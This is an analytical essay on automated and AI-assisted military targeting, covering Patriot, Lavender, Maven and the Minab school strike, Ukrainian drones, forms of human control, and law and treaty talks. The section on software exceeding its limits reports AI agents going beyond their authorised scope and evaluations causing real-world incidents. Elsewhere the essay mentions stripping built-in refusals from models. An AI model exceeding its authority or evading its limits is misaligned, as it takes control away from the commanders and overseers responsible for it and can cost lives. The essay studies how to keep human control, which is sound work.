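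A system that rarely makes mistakes can still be dangerous. Two aircraft lost in 41,000 sorties is about one in 20,000, although not every sortie passed within Patriot's reach. But Patriot had only nine real missiles to engage, so the two mistakes made up nearly a fifth of its engagements. A crew that knew how rare Iraqi missiles were compared with allied aircraft would have had good reason to doubt the alarm. The board recommended giving operators more control over the battery.

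More control helps only if the operators can use it. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for decades, argued in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that the Army had trained crews to follow routines without giving them the expertise to supervise an automated system. The Tornado's crew died partly because the soldiers at the battery lacked both that expertise and independent information about the track.

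It is hard to fix both kinds of failure with one rule about how much to trust the machine. The Vincennes crew would probably have held fire if they had relied more on what Aegis measured, and the Patriot crew if they had relied less on how their system classified the track. But the Aegis altitude reading was a measurement, while the Patriot classification was an inference about what the aircraft was. A navy could reasonably teach its crews to trust measurements much more than inferences.

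### Lavender in Gaza

In both shootdowns the crew believed an attack was imminent. There is much less time pressure when software selects people for later strikes, yet the reported reviews were shorter. For *'Lavender'*, an investigation for the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, Yuval Abraham (2024) interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war in Gaza. They described Lavender as a program that rated how likely people were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. They said that at its peak it had marked as many as 37,000 people.

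One of these officers gave the figure of 20 seconds per target, which Hill and Gerras use to show how people defer to machines. Abraham's sources said the main check was that the target was a man. This check would catch a woman whom Lavender had listed by mistake, but not a male relative of a fighter, a police officer or someone with the same name as a militant. The officers said an earlier check of several hundred names had found the program right about 90 per cent of the time. If that rate held for all 37,000, about 3,700 people were listed by mistake.

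The Israeli military denied the central claim, saying it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether a person is one. In a statement published by The Guardian, it called Lavender "simply a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources", and said analysts must examine each target independently. Both accounts describe a computer system that brought together information about suspected militants, but they differ on whether it scored people and how seriously anyone checked the result.

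No outside body has examined the program or its records, so the claim rests on the six officers' accounts. The officers had direct knowledge and their accounts were broadly consistent, but they were anonymous, and some were critical of what they had taken part in. Twenty seconds may have been typical only of one officer's work during one part of the war. The Israeli military had a legal and political interest in denying that its reviews were a formality.

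If the officers are right, the haste was mostly a choice. One officer spending 20 seconds on each of 37,000 names would need about 206 hours. Fifty officers working eight-hour days could have spent ten minutes on each name and finished in about 16 days, and no incoming missile limited the time they had. Some strikes had to happen quickly because a person might leave a building, but deciding whether that person was a militant did not have to be quick. Lavender is evidence that review can shrink when commanders want many targets, not that people think too slowly to do it.

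### Maven in the war with Iran

The United States used targeting software much more widely when it attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. The Maven Smart System, built by the American company Palantir, combines satellite images, drone video, radar data and other intelligence. According to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026), it also classifies targets, recommends weapons and prepares strike packages. Anthropic's language model Claude, which runs inside Maven, ranks targets by importance and drafts legal justifications for the strikes.

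American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war. The Pentagon announced a total of 13,000 in the first weeks, according to Wattan News Agency's *أسرار حرب إيران.. ماذا يخفي البنتاغون عن العالم؟*, an Arabic summary of an article in The Atlantic. If those weeks lasted 38 days, the average was about 340 targets a day, far fewer than on the first day. Much of the first day's list probably came from years of earlier intelligence, while later targets had to be found during the war.

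In *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare*, an official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses imagery for the US government, told Manson that the United States could once hit fewer than 100 targets a day. The official said computer vision raised this to 1,000 and language models raised it to 5,000. If the official was right, the average pace in Iran was only about 7 per cent of capacity, so something other than target production probably limited the pace, perhaps the number of aircraft and missiles or of things worth hitting.

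War on the Rocks divides the first day by its thousand strikes and gets about 86 seconds per targeting decision. That assumes one person made every decision in turn, starting that morning. Twenty reviewers working in parallel would have had almost half an hour for each target, and more if they had started the week before. The figure is a useful warning about workload, but it does not measure how long anyone looked at a target.

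The strongest claim for AI's speed in this war is about warning aircrews, not choosing targets. Seck (2026), in *AI tool has ‘saved a lot of aircraft’ in Epic Fury*, reports Senate testimony by Lieutenant General Michael Conley, the head of Air Force Special Operations Command. Aircraft over Iran needed top-secret intelligence about threats, but their crews could receive it only after someone had converted it to a lower classification. Conley said this took people 20 to 30 minutes, but a small team using AI tools did it in two or three seconds, with humans on the loop.

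That is 400 to 900 times faster, and the time saved matters directly here because an aircraft flying at 100 metres a second covers 120 km in 20 minutes, and could pass over a missile launcher before the warning arrived. The software had a narrow function, and the pilot still decided where to fly. Conley said the command had data indicating that the tool had saved many aircraft, but he was describing his own organisation's success, and it is hard to know how many would have been lost without the warnings. Careless conversion could also expose a secret source, and a two-second review is unlikely to prevent this.

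### The school at Minab

On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk cruise missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A United Nations fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Other reports put the number at 168 or more. The school stood on land that was once part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guard base.

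The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) gives the fullest account of how this happened, based on officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation who spoke anonymously to Bloomberg. American records still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. Satellite images showed that walls and separate entrances divided it from the base by about 2017, and a 2018 image showed painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. In 2019 an analyst noticed changes and recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database.

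Staff fed the site into Maven with its old classification, along with other possible targets, and it became a recommended target for the first day. Preparing such lists had taken staff hours in earlier wars, and the officials said Maven cut much of the work to several minutes. They also said some staff at Central Command, the headquarters running the war, relied on Maven too much and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent information. It is unclear why they expected this. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

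This resembles automation bias, but the experiments on human checking mostly tested how people respond to wrong advice. At Minab, according to these officials, people assumed the information was good because they saw no warning. A reviewer who believes that software checks the age of intelligence has a reason not to check it, and a later reviewer may assume that the earlier one did. Palantir has since added a feature that re-examines the intelligence behind a target for inconsistencies. It has already caught some anomalies, according to a person familiar with the matter cited by the newspaper, which suggests that other old entries remained in the system.

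Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had also cut most of the Pentagon's staff for preventing civilian harm, whose review might have helped. Central Command's team had fallen from ten people to one. None of these specialists looked at the school before the strike. Their review had become routine but was not mandatory, and the officials could not say whether it would have stopped the attack. A specialist who opened the school's website would almost certainly have recognized that it was a school, but someone would have needed a reason to look for the site.

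Several people have blamed humans rather than AI. Former military officials told Semafor that people had given Maven outdated data, Military Times reports. Retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a person made the final decision. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, said humans kept the final authority over what to strike and when, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*. The software could still have contributed, because a person can make the final decision after software has put the wrong building on the list and removed the hours in which someone might have noticed the mistake.

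It is harder to judge how much those hours mattered because outdated records and unheeded doubts led to a similar disaster long before Maven, when staff prepared targets by hand. In May 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The intended target was a Yugoslav arms agency, but military databases still listed the embassy at its former address. George Tenet, then director of the CIA, told Congress that an intelligence officer had raised doubts about the target before the attack but had not stopped it. More time at Minab would have given people another chance to catch the error, but they might still have missed it.

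The official findings remain incomplete. The UN mission reported in September that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target, and that this failure "went beyond negligence". It found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, but news accounts differ on which crime. EconoTimes quotes the crime of attacking a civilian object, while Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* quotes the crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, in a passage that also covers a strike on the town of Lamerd. The mission was judging whether the United States met its legal duties, which apply whether or not a state uses software.

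The Pentagon opened its investigation in March. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, CNN reported in July that the military had delayed a related review of the intelligence. Bloomberg reported in October that senior officials planned to hold back the main report until after the midterm elections. The main report was still unpublished in late November, according to The Atlantic, as relayed by Wattan News Agency. There is good evidence for the error in the records and the use of Maven, but not for exactly what the software contributed. It would help to know what Maven displayed about the site, whether it ranked the school higher than a person would have, and how long each reviewer spent on it.

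Whatever those details turn out to be, the school was a fixed building that had been in the records for years. The deadline came from the administration's demand for an overwhelming first day, meant to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond. Surprise may be a good military reason for striking many targets at once, but planners can still check each target beforehand or leave out those they have not had time to check.

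### Drones that lose their operators in Ukraine

In Ukraine, drones have taken over part of the operator's job because the radio link can fail. A pilot usually steers a small attack drone by radio, watching video from its camera. Russian and Ukrainian forces both jam these signals, and hills or buildings can block them as the drone descends. The pilot may lose control in the last few hundred metres before the target.

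Terminal guidance lets a drone finish an attack after it loses the pilot's signal. The pilot finds a vehicle and marks it on the screen, and image-recognition software tracks it and steers the drone towards it. A drone that loses its signal 500 metres from the target and flies at 25 metres a second needs 20 seconds to arrive. A human pilot could easily react fast enough to steer it for those 20 seconds, but the software has to take over because the pilot's commands no longer reach the drone.

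Kateryna Bondar of CSIS reported in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025) that such guidance raises drones' hit rate from 10–20 per cent to about 70–80 per cent. At the midpoints of those ranges, a unit would need about seven drones per hit without it and fewer than two with it. These figures probably reflect good conditions and come from people who build or use the systems, but even half the improvement would be valuable to an army short of drones and pilots.

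Both sides also fly drones that trail a thin fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming cannot affect, so the pilot keeps the video and the controls until impact. The cable adds weight, limits range and can snag, but units accept this partly because it keeps a capable human pilot in control. That is good evidence that the main weakness was the radio link rather than slow human thinking, which a cable would not fix.

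It is much harder for software to find a target on its own than to follow one that a person has marked. Ihor Matviyuk, director of Aero Center, a Ukrainian company that builds semi-autonomous drones, told Military Times that automatic targeting captures less than half of targets because they are camouflaged. His company sells such drones, so he had a commercial reason to claim a higher figure. The same article puts Maven's accuracy at identifying objects at roughly 60 per cent. A soldier may recognise a hidden vehicle from tyre tracks leading into a hedge, but software that looks for the outline of a tank will miss it.

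The pilot therefore has control when marking the vehicle but loses it once the signal is gone. If civilians walk up to the vehicle in the last 20 seconds, nobody can call the drone off. An artillery shell can't be called off in flight either, but a drone, unlike a shell, can lose track of one vehicle and start following another.

### Secrecy, missing comparisons and interested witnesses

Investigators can explain the Vincennes and Patriot disasters in detail because allied or civilian deaths forced governments to publish findings and the systems recorded much of what happened. Governments disclose less about wars in progress. CBS News' *Trump administration calls itself the most transparent* reports that the administration was giving the public less information about the Iran war even as its costs mounted. Manson learned of at least two highly secret weapons, one flying and one underwater,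 that could find, select and kill targets by themselves in the defence of Taiwan. They have no known combat record, and nobody outside a small group can say how well they work.

Even a full account of Minab would not show how often such errors happen. Suppose planners using Maven choose the wrong building once in 1,000 targets, and planners working by hand do so once in 500. Using Maven would halve the error rate. But if planners approve 1,000 targets a day with Maven and 100 without it, they would approve one wrong strike a day with Maven and one every five days without it. To measure the real rates, an armed force would need to examine a random sample of strikes planned with Maven, including ones nobody complained about, and compare them with strikes planned by hand, but no such comparison is public.

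Almost everyone who describes these systems has something to gain or lose. Palantir wants to keep its contracts, generals want money for successful programmes, and officials under investigation may prefer to blame a tool or an earlier office. Manson reports that Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who led Maven, believed the military could improve AI only by using it in real wars before it was ready. Deployment under that policy shows that commanders wanted the software, but it is weak evidence that the software had passed a demanding test.

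Some of the testimony is more convincing because it goes against the witness's interest. Matviyuk played down what automatic targeting can do, and Pentagon officials described their own institution's failures. At a hearing in September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control of decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). If the accounts of Lavender and Minab are right, human approval did not ensure control in either case.

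None of these systems did a commander's job. Phalanx and Trophy fire at objects about to hit them, a guided drone chases a vehicle its pilot has marked, and Maven helps staff produce a list of targets faster. In Iran, people decided to go to war, demanded an overwhelming first day and chose to hit the Revolutionary Guard's navy early. Lacey and other believers in machine command could reply, correctly, that combat records always describe past technology. But no combat record yet supports their forecast that software will choose the battles and direct the forces in them.

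## Forms of human control when there is no time to approve each action

A captain who has no time to approve each shot can still control a missile defence, mostly by deciding something before the missile appears. Suppose a warship expects an attack at some point between 8 p.m. and 2 a.m. Airliners use an airway to the north, and a ferry will cross to the east at about nine. The captain wants to protect the ship without hitting either, and can give that order in five forms:

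| Form of control | The captain's order | If the captain then does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Approving each shot | Show me each threat and wait for permission | The ship does not fire |
| Holding a veto | Announce each shot, then fire unless I object | The ship fires at whatever the system has chosen |
| Pre-delegation | Until 2 a.m., fire at fast, low tracks heading for us, except over the ferry's route | The ship fires only at tracks that fit the description |
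| Stating intent | Keep the ship able to fight until 2 a.m. and keep civilians safe | The system chooses whether to fire, jam, use decoys or turn the ship |
| Slowing or stopping everything | Cease all automatic fire | The ship has no automatic defence until someone switches it back on |

### Approval and veto

Approving each shot lets the captain decide with the most current information. The captain can see that a track is climbing, or hear that the ferry is late, and hold fire. But each approval takes time. In the earlier timing example, the captain had 55 seconds to decide on the slower missile and 10 on the faster one. A captain who needs 10 seconds per track could handle five slower missiles arriving together, but only one faster missile.

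With a veto, the captain can leave the obvious missiles to the system and spend all 55 seconds on one doubtful track. After the interceptor launches, the captain can stop it only if it has a self-destruct command, and only during its flight, which lasts about five seconds in the timing example.

When the captain is too busy to answer an alarm, a system that requires approval holds fire, while one that allows a veto shoots. Suppose the captain misses 20 of every 100 alarms. If 90 of the 100 are real missiles, requiring approval leaves about 18 missiles unanswered, while a veto lets through about two wrong shots. If only 10 are real, approval leaves about two missiles unanswered, while a veto lets through about 18 wrong shots. A veto therefore suits situations where most alarms are likely to be real, while approval is better when the sky is full of friendly aircraft, as it was when Patriot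 shot down the Tornado. Approval also suits planned strikes on buildings, because planners can usually extend the deadline.

### Limits set in advance

Pre-delegation lets the captain spend an hour in the afternoon on a decision that the ship will carry out in a second that night. The captain could start with the rule from the Aegis example, which covers fast, low tracks that head for the ship and do not identify themselves as friendly. The captain could also make the rule expire at 2 a.m., exclude the ferry's route and allow no more than 12 interceptors. The *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from the UN expert group on lethal autonomous weapons (GGE on LAWS), considers similar limits on target types, duration, area and number of engagements.

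The time limit matters because harmless aircraft sometimes fit the rule by accident. Suppose 40 friendly aircraft pass each hour and one in 2,000 fits it, perhaps a fighter flying home low with a broken transponder. If the rule were on for six hours a night, the ship would fire at a friendly aircraft about once every eight nights on average. If the captain switched it on only for the half-hour after a warning, and there was one warning a night, that would fall to once every 100 nights.

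The same limits can leave gaps in the defence. A missile that dives from high altitude does not fit the rule, and an enemy who learns of the 12-interceptor limit can send 13 missiles. Under the American directive on autonomous weapons, a system that cannot finish an engagement within the intended time and area must stop or get further input from its operator. If the ship needs permission to fire after its twelfth interceptor, the crew must go back to approving each shot while missiles are still coming in.

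Pre-delegation works best where few harmless things resemble the target, as with a missile approaching a ship or a rocket approaching a tank. It also suits actions that people can easily reverse, such as disconnecting an infected computer.

### Stating intent

A statement of intent can cover events that the author of a rule did not foresee. A capable system ordered to keep the ship able to fight and civilians safe might deal with the diving missile, or move the ship behind a headland and avoid firing. It might also decide that the enemy would not risk hitting the ferry, and hide the ship behind it. A trained officer would know that using civilians as a shield is a crime, even if the captain had not mentioned it.

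Jensen and Kwon (2025), in *The U.S. Army, Artificial Intelligence, and Mission Command*, think a soldier could convey intent to a swarm of drones if the soldier and the software shared enough points of reference. The soldier would state the objective, its purpose, and any limits and preferences. The software could reply with an estimate of how well its plan served the objective and how likely it was to succeed. Jensen and Kwon want the Army to collect examples from training that both people and machines could refer to.

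That reply is an important safeguard, because it could reveal the plan to hide behind the ferry while there is still time to forbid it. It can't help in the last ten seconds, because a language model is too slow. Against the faster missile, someone must already have turned the captain's intent into firing rules. An intent document as long as Lacey's would also give the staff far more possible misunderstandings to look for.

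*Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It* (Nichols, 2026) argues that commanders should treat AI agents as subordinates and trust them to follow intent when communications fail. Nichols is a US Air Force cyber officer, but his evidence comes mostly from a hobby project in which dozens of agents run on computers in his basement and look for cheap hardware. When they fail, he loses his own money.

For the armed forces, Nichols proposes year-long trials in which ten people command each unit of agents. The trials would start with intelligence and cyber operations and would not extend to physical force. Nichols is enthusiastic about agents that act on a commander's intent, but would not yet give them control of a ship's missiles. For now, such agents are better suited to long reconnaissance missions beyond radio contact, where a mistake is less likely to kill anyone.

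### Software that goes beyond its limits

Both pre-delegation and intent depend on the system staying within its authority, which some of the most advanced agents failed to do in 2026. In September, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra and that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

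According to Nichols, Anthropic found that three of its evaluations had caused incidents in the real world. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it to them. A military equivalent would be a program that has been told it is in an exercise when someone has loaded its launchers with live missiles. People could die even if its instructions were clear and it followed them faithfully.

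These cases are weak evidence against a narrow missile defence. A program that compares speed, height and heading with fixed numbers does not look for another way to reach its goal, and Phalanx cannot hit a target far beyond its range whatever its software does. The cases are much stronger evidence against giving a general agent access to weapons and relying on written instructions to restrain it. A safer design would set limits the agent cannot change, for example by using a launcher that needs a key or giving a drone only 20 minutes of fuel.

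Agents that respect their limits in 999 tasks out of 1,000 will still exceed their authority about ten times a day if they perform 10,000 tasks daily. These breaches may also come all at once, because copies of a model share its flaws. By contrast, as Nichols himself observes, one soldier's bad day does not affect a thousand others.

A second program could check each decision before the weapon fires. An article in War on the Rocks proposes using AI as a "live red team" that keeps testing recommended targets against legal, ethical and strategic criteria. Unlike a person, it could keep pace with the system it checks, and it might have caught the plan to hide behind the ferry. But if both programs come from the same model or use the same outdated records, they may make the same mistake. Designers would have to test them together on known errors, as they would test a human reviewer.

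### Stopping the whole system

If the ship starts firing at chaff or at the ferry, the captain can switch off all automatic fire without first working out what went wrong, but this leaves the ship open to a real attack. Against the faster missile, even a five-second pause uses half the time available for the decision. Less drastically, the captain could make the system wait 20 seconds between salvos, which would limit the damage from a repeated error but would let some missiles through in a large attack.

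The 2010 Flash Crash is the best-known case of a brief halt interrupting fast programs that were reacting to one another. The American market regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, reconstructed it in a joint report that year. On the afternoon of 6 May, an investment firm started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts tied to the share market, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-speed trading programs bought contracts and resold them to one another, which raised the volume and made the selling program sell faster. The price fell by more than 5 per cent in four and a half minutes.

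At 2:45:28 p.m. the exchange's software halted trading in the contract for five seconds. During the halt, selling pressure eased somewhat and more buyers appeared. The price steadied when trading resumed and soon began to recover. The timing makes it likely that the halt helped, though the price might have recovered anyway.

The halt was a form of pre-delegation, because the exchange had chosen the conditions for it beforehand and nobody there made a decision during those five seconds. A navy could similarly program its defences to pause after, say, six interceptors have failed to hit anything, since those misses may mean that the targets are not real.

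The halt also covered only one contract. Many individual shares kept falling, some to a cent. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices, but nobody can undo a missile strike that way.

### Why enemies have no shared exchange

Every trade in that contract passed through one exchange, which could stop all the traders at the same instant, so none of them gained by ignoring the halt. Opposing fleets share no system that can stop them both, so if one pauses for five seconds, the other can attack during the pause. Scharre, who compares stock trading with war in *Army of None*, points out that war has no referee to call a time-out. Even if both sides wanted to pause, each would need to know that the other had stopped, and an enemy could jam or fake the signal.

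One side can still slow an exchange by itself. In the earlier example, two programs traded electronic attacks, with one response every two seconds, and each response used 20 per cent more force than the last. If one side limits its program to 80 per cent of the force it received, each pair of responses multiplies the force by 1.2 × 0.8, or 0.96, and after a minute the force has fallen to about 54 per cent of its original level. But if the enemy's program answers with 30 per cent more force, the exchange still grows. The restrained side also takes more damage than it inflicts, which it may tolerate from jamming but not from missiles.

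Agreements made before a crisis can help both sides avoid such an exchange. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which barred their ships from simulating attacks on each other and set up regular talks about incidents. A modern version could require uncrewed vessels to keep a minimum distance from the other side's ships, or to give a standard signal when they malfunction. Each side can see whether the other follows rules like these. A promise to keep a human in the loop is much harder to check, because drones that look identical can run different software. Hill and Gerras also expect rivals to build autonomous weapons in any case.

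A hotline is too slow to use during a ten-second engagement, but afterwards one government can use it to tell the other that a shot was a mistake and that it has switched the system off. The other government may suspect a trick, but the call gives it a reason to wait before retaliating. Such a call is most useful before a war has begun, when both sides may still want to avoid one.

Governments can also agree to keep some decisions out of such exchanges. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

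### What the law requires of the captain

The law of armed conflict puts its duties on people and states, not on weapons. The duty of distinction requires them to attack only military targets, not civilians. The duty of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". That wording comes from a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not ratified the addition, but it accepts both duties.

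These rules do not require a person to approve each shot. An incoming missile is plainly a military target, and the captain can consider in the afternoon whether a stray interceptor might hit the ferry, which is why the order excludes the ferry's route. But people must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes clear that the target is civilian or that the harm to civilians would be excessive. If the ferry leaves late and takes another route, someone on the captain's ship has to notice and change the limits. The longer or wider the delegation, the less likely the captain's judgement is to still fit the facts when the weapon fires.

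A lawful attack can still be a bad idea. War on the Rocks describes a British practice in which a legal adviser considers whether a strike would be lawful and a policy adviser considers whether it would be wise. In the essay's hypothetical case, an enemy commander is a lawful target but is also in contact with a faction exploring a ceasefire, and killing him would probably end the talks. Someone writing a rule the day before could not have allowed for talks they didn't know about. Shooting down a missile seldom raises this problem, which is another reason pre-delegation suits defence better than attacks on people.

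The duty to take care is clearer than responsibility for the result. The US Department of Defense's *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023) confirms that people who authorise, direct or operate autonomous weapons must use appropriate care and follow the law of war. But war crimes generally require intent, knowledge or at least recklessness. If a captain set sensible limits and the system still destroyed an airliner, the captain would probably not have committed a war crime.

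The state can still compensate victims' families. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of those killed on Iran Air Flight 655, without admitting legal liability.

Nichols says a commander can delegate authority down a chain of agents but not answerability, because an agent has no career to lose and no guilty mind. He would leave all of it with the commander, and would have each unit record its model versions, orders, agents' tasks and human interventions. These records would help investigators tell whether a captain set reckless limits or an engineer ignored a known fault. It would still be unfair to punish a captain for a failure that nobody could have foreseen.

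### Directive 3000.09 and its revision

The American directive on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* explained before the 2023 revision that the directive does not ban any autonomous weapons or use the phrase "human in the loop". Any of the five orders on the ship could satisfy it, depending on the weapon and the situation. That flexibility is reasonable for missile defence, but it makes the rule hard to enforce because officials can disagree about what is appropriate.

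The directive also excludes some of the fastest and most secret operations. It does not cover autonomous cyber capabilities, though human review may cause the most delay in cyber defence. Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that the directive does not apply to the CIA, which has used armed drones.

In June 2026 President Trump told the armed forces to adopt AI faster (Weaver 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). A White House memorandum that month ordered a 90-day review of the directive. According to Nichols, the update must ensure that autonomous systems "respect the chain of command". The deadline fell in early September, and on 31 August Nichols still described the existing directive as the one in force.

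The Pentagon's targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" on decisions made with AI but, according to NDTV, does not provide them.

The Pentagon is planning a new command for autonomous weapons. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported on the next steps on 2 December, two months after Hegseth proposed the command. A single command could set consistent limits on these weapons. It might also come to favour looser limits, since its importance would depend on how widely the armed forces used the weapons.

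### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Early in 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic fought over whether a supplier could limit how the Pentagon used its models. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, while Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. In a public statement on 26 February, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that fully autonomous weapons might become critical to national defence but argued that current frontier models were not reliable enough to run them.

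Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's spokesman, said the department did not want AI weapons that operate without human involvement, but would not let a company dictate its operational decisions. On 27 February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk. The war with Iran began the next day, while Claude was still running inside Maven. Anthropic sued in March.

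The two sides disagreed less about the weapons than about who should make the final decision. The Pentagon's objection to depending on a company's permission was reasonable, because a commander in battle cannot wait for lawyers to interpret a contract, and voters can remove a government but not a company's board. Anthropic had good reason to doubt reliability, and the later reports of agents exceeding their authority support those doubts. A maker that knows its product is unfit for a purpose should say so, and may reasonably refuse to sell it for that purpose.

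Nichols sees the order to drop Anthropic as a warning that a dispute with a supplier can disable a military system before an enemy does anything. He wants units to run models they control and can retrain, which would also remove the supplier as an outside check. Nichols strips out the refusals that companies build into the models he uses at home. He suggests that military engineers could do the same, then train the models on the law of war and have officials test them before use. A human officer must refuse a plainly unlawful order, so the tests would need to show that the altered model would still refuse one.

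The dispute hardly matters for a ship under attack, because models like Claude are too slow to make the last-second decision. It matters more for software that drafts the firing rules, picks targets for later strikes or directs drones for hours.

### The UN weapons convention

International rules could set some of these limits for all countries, but governments have not agreed on how strict the rules should be. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons restricts weapons that cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately. Its members have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years, but they decide by consensus, so a few countries can block a rule that the rest support.

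The convention's expert group met formally for 30 days between 2024 and 2026 and adopted its final report on 4 September 2026. Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, presented the report to a preparatory meeting a week later. According to an automatic transcript (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*), he said the agreed text requires control and human judgement to ensure compliance with the law. He said it also calls for people to be able to understand how such weapons will be used and what effects to expect, and covers responsibility for the results.

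At the same meeting, Austria complained that a few delegations had forced through fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared. Russia saw no need for new restrictions and wanted each state to choose its own form of human control. In another United Nations transcript, Türkiye said that the wording creates no new legal standard and does not require constant direct control. Under those readings, a government could claim to keep human control while delegating authority for six hours, or even while giving people a veto they have no time to use.

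The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, wanted firmer limits than those in the July draft. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) supported a ban on using autonomous weapons where people cannot anticipate and limit their effects. It also asked for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, and for targets to be restricted to objects that are military by nature, such as missiles, tanks and warships. Earlier drafts had included that restriction.

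The ICRC's additions would still allow the ship to defend itself automatically against missiles, but not to fire automatically at a fishing boat that an enemy crew was using to spot targets. The boat might be a lawful target while the crew was aboard, but it could be back in civilian use by the time the weapon struck. The ICRC gives a similar example of a civilian bus that soldiers use temporarily. These limits fit the combat evidence fairly well, since the case for automatic fire is strongest against objects that arrive fast and have no civilian use.

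The convention's review conference met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November. Just before it, Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots called for a one-year mandate to negotiate binding rules, in Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026). Governments instead gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding agreement finished by the end of 2026. UN disarmament chief Izumi Nakamitsu said a binding agreement was still possible, while the ICRC regretted a missed opportunity.

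In October, 163 states supported a UN General Assembly committee resolution calling for negotiations. If a few countries keep blocking a binding protocol, the others could write a treaty elsewhere, as supporters of bans on landmines and cluster munitions did. That treaty would not bind countries that refused to join, which might include those building the fastest weapons.
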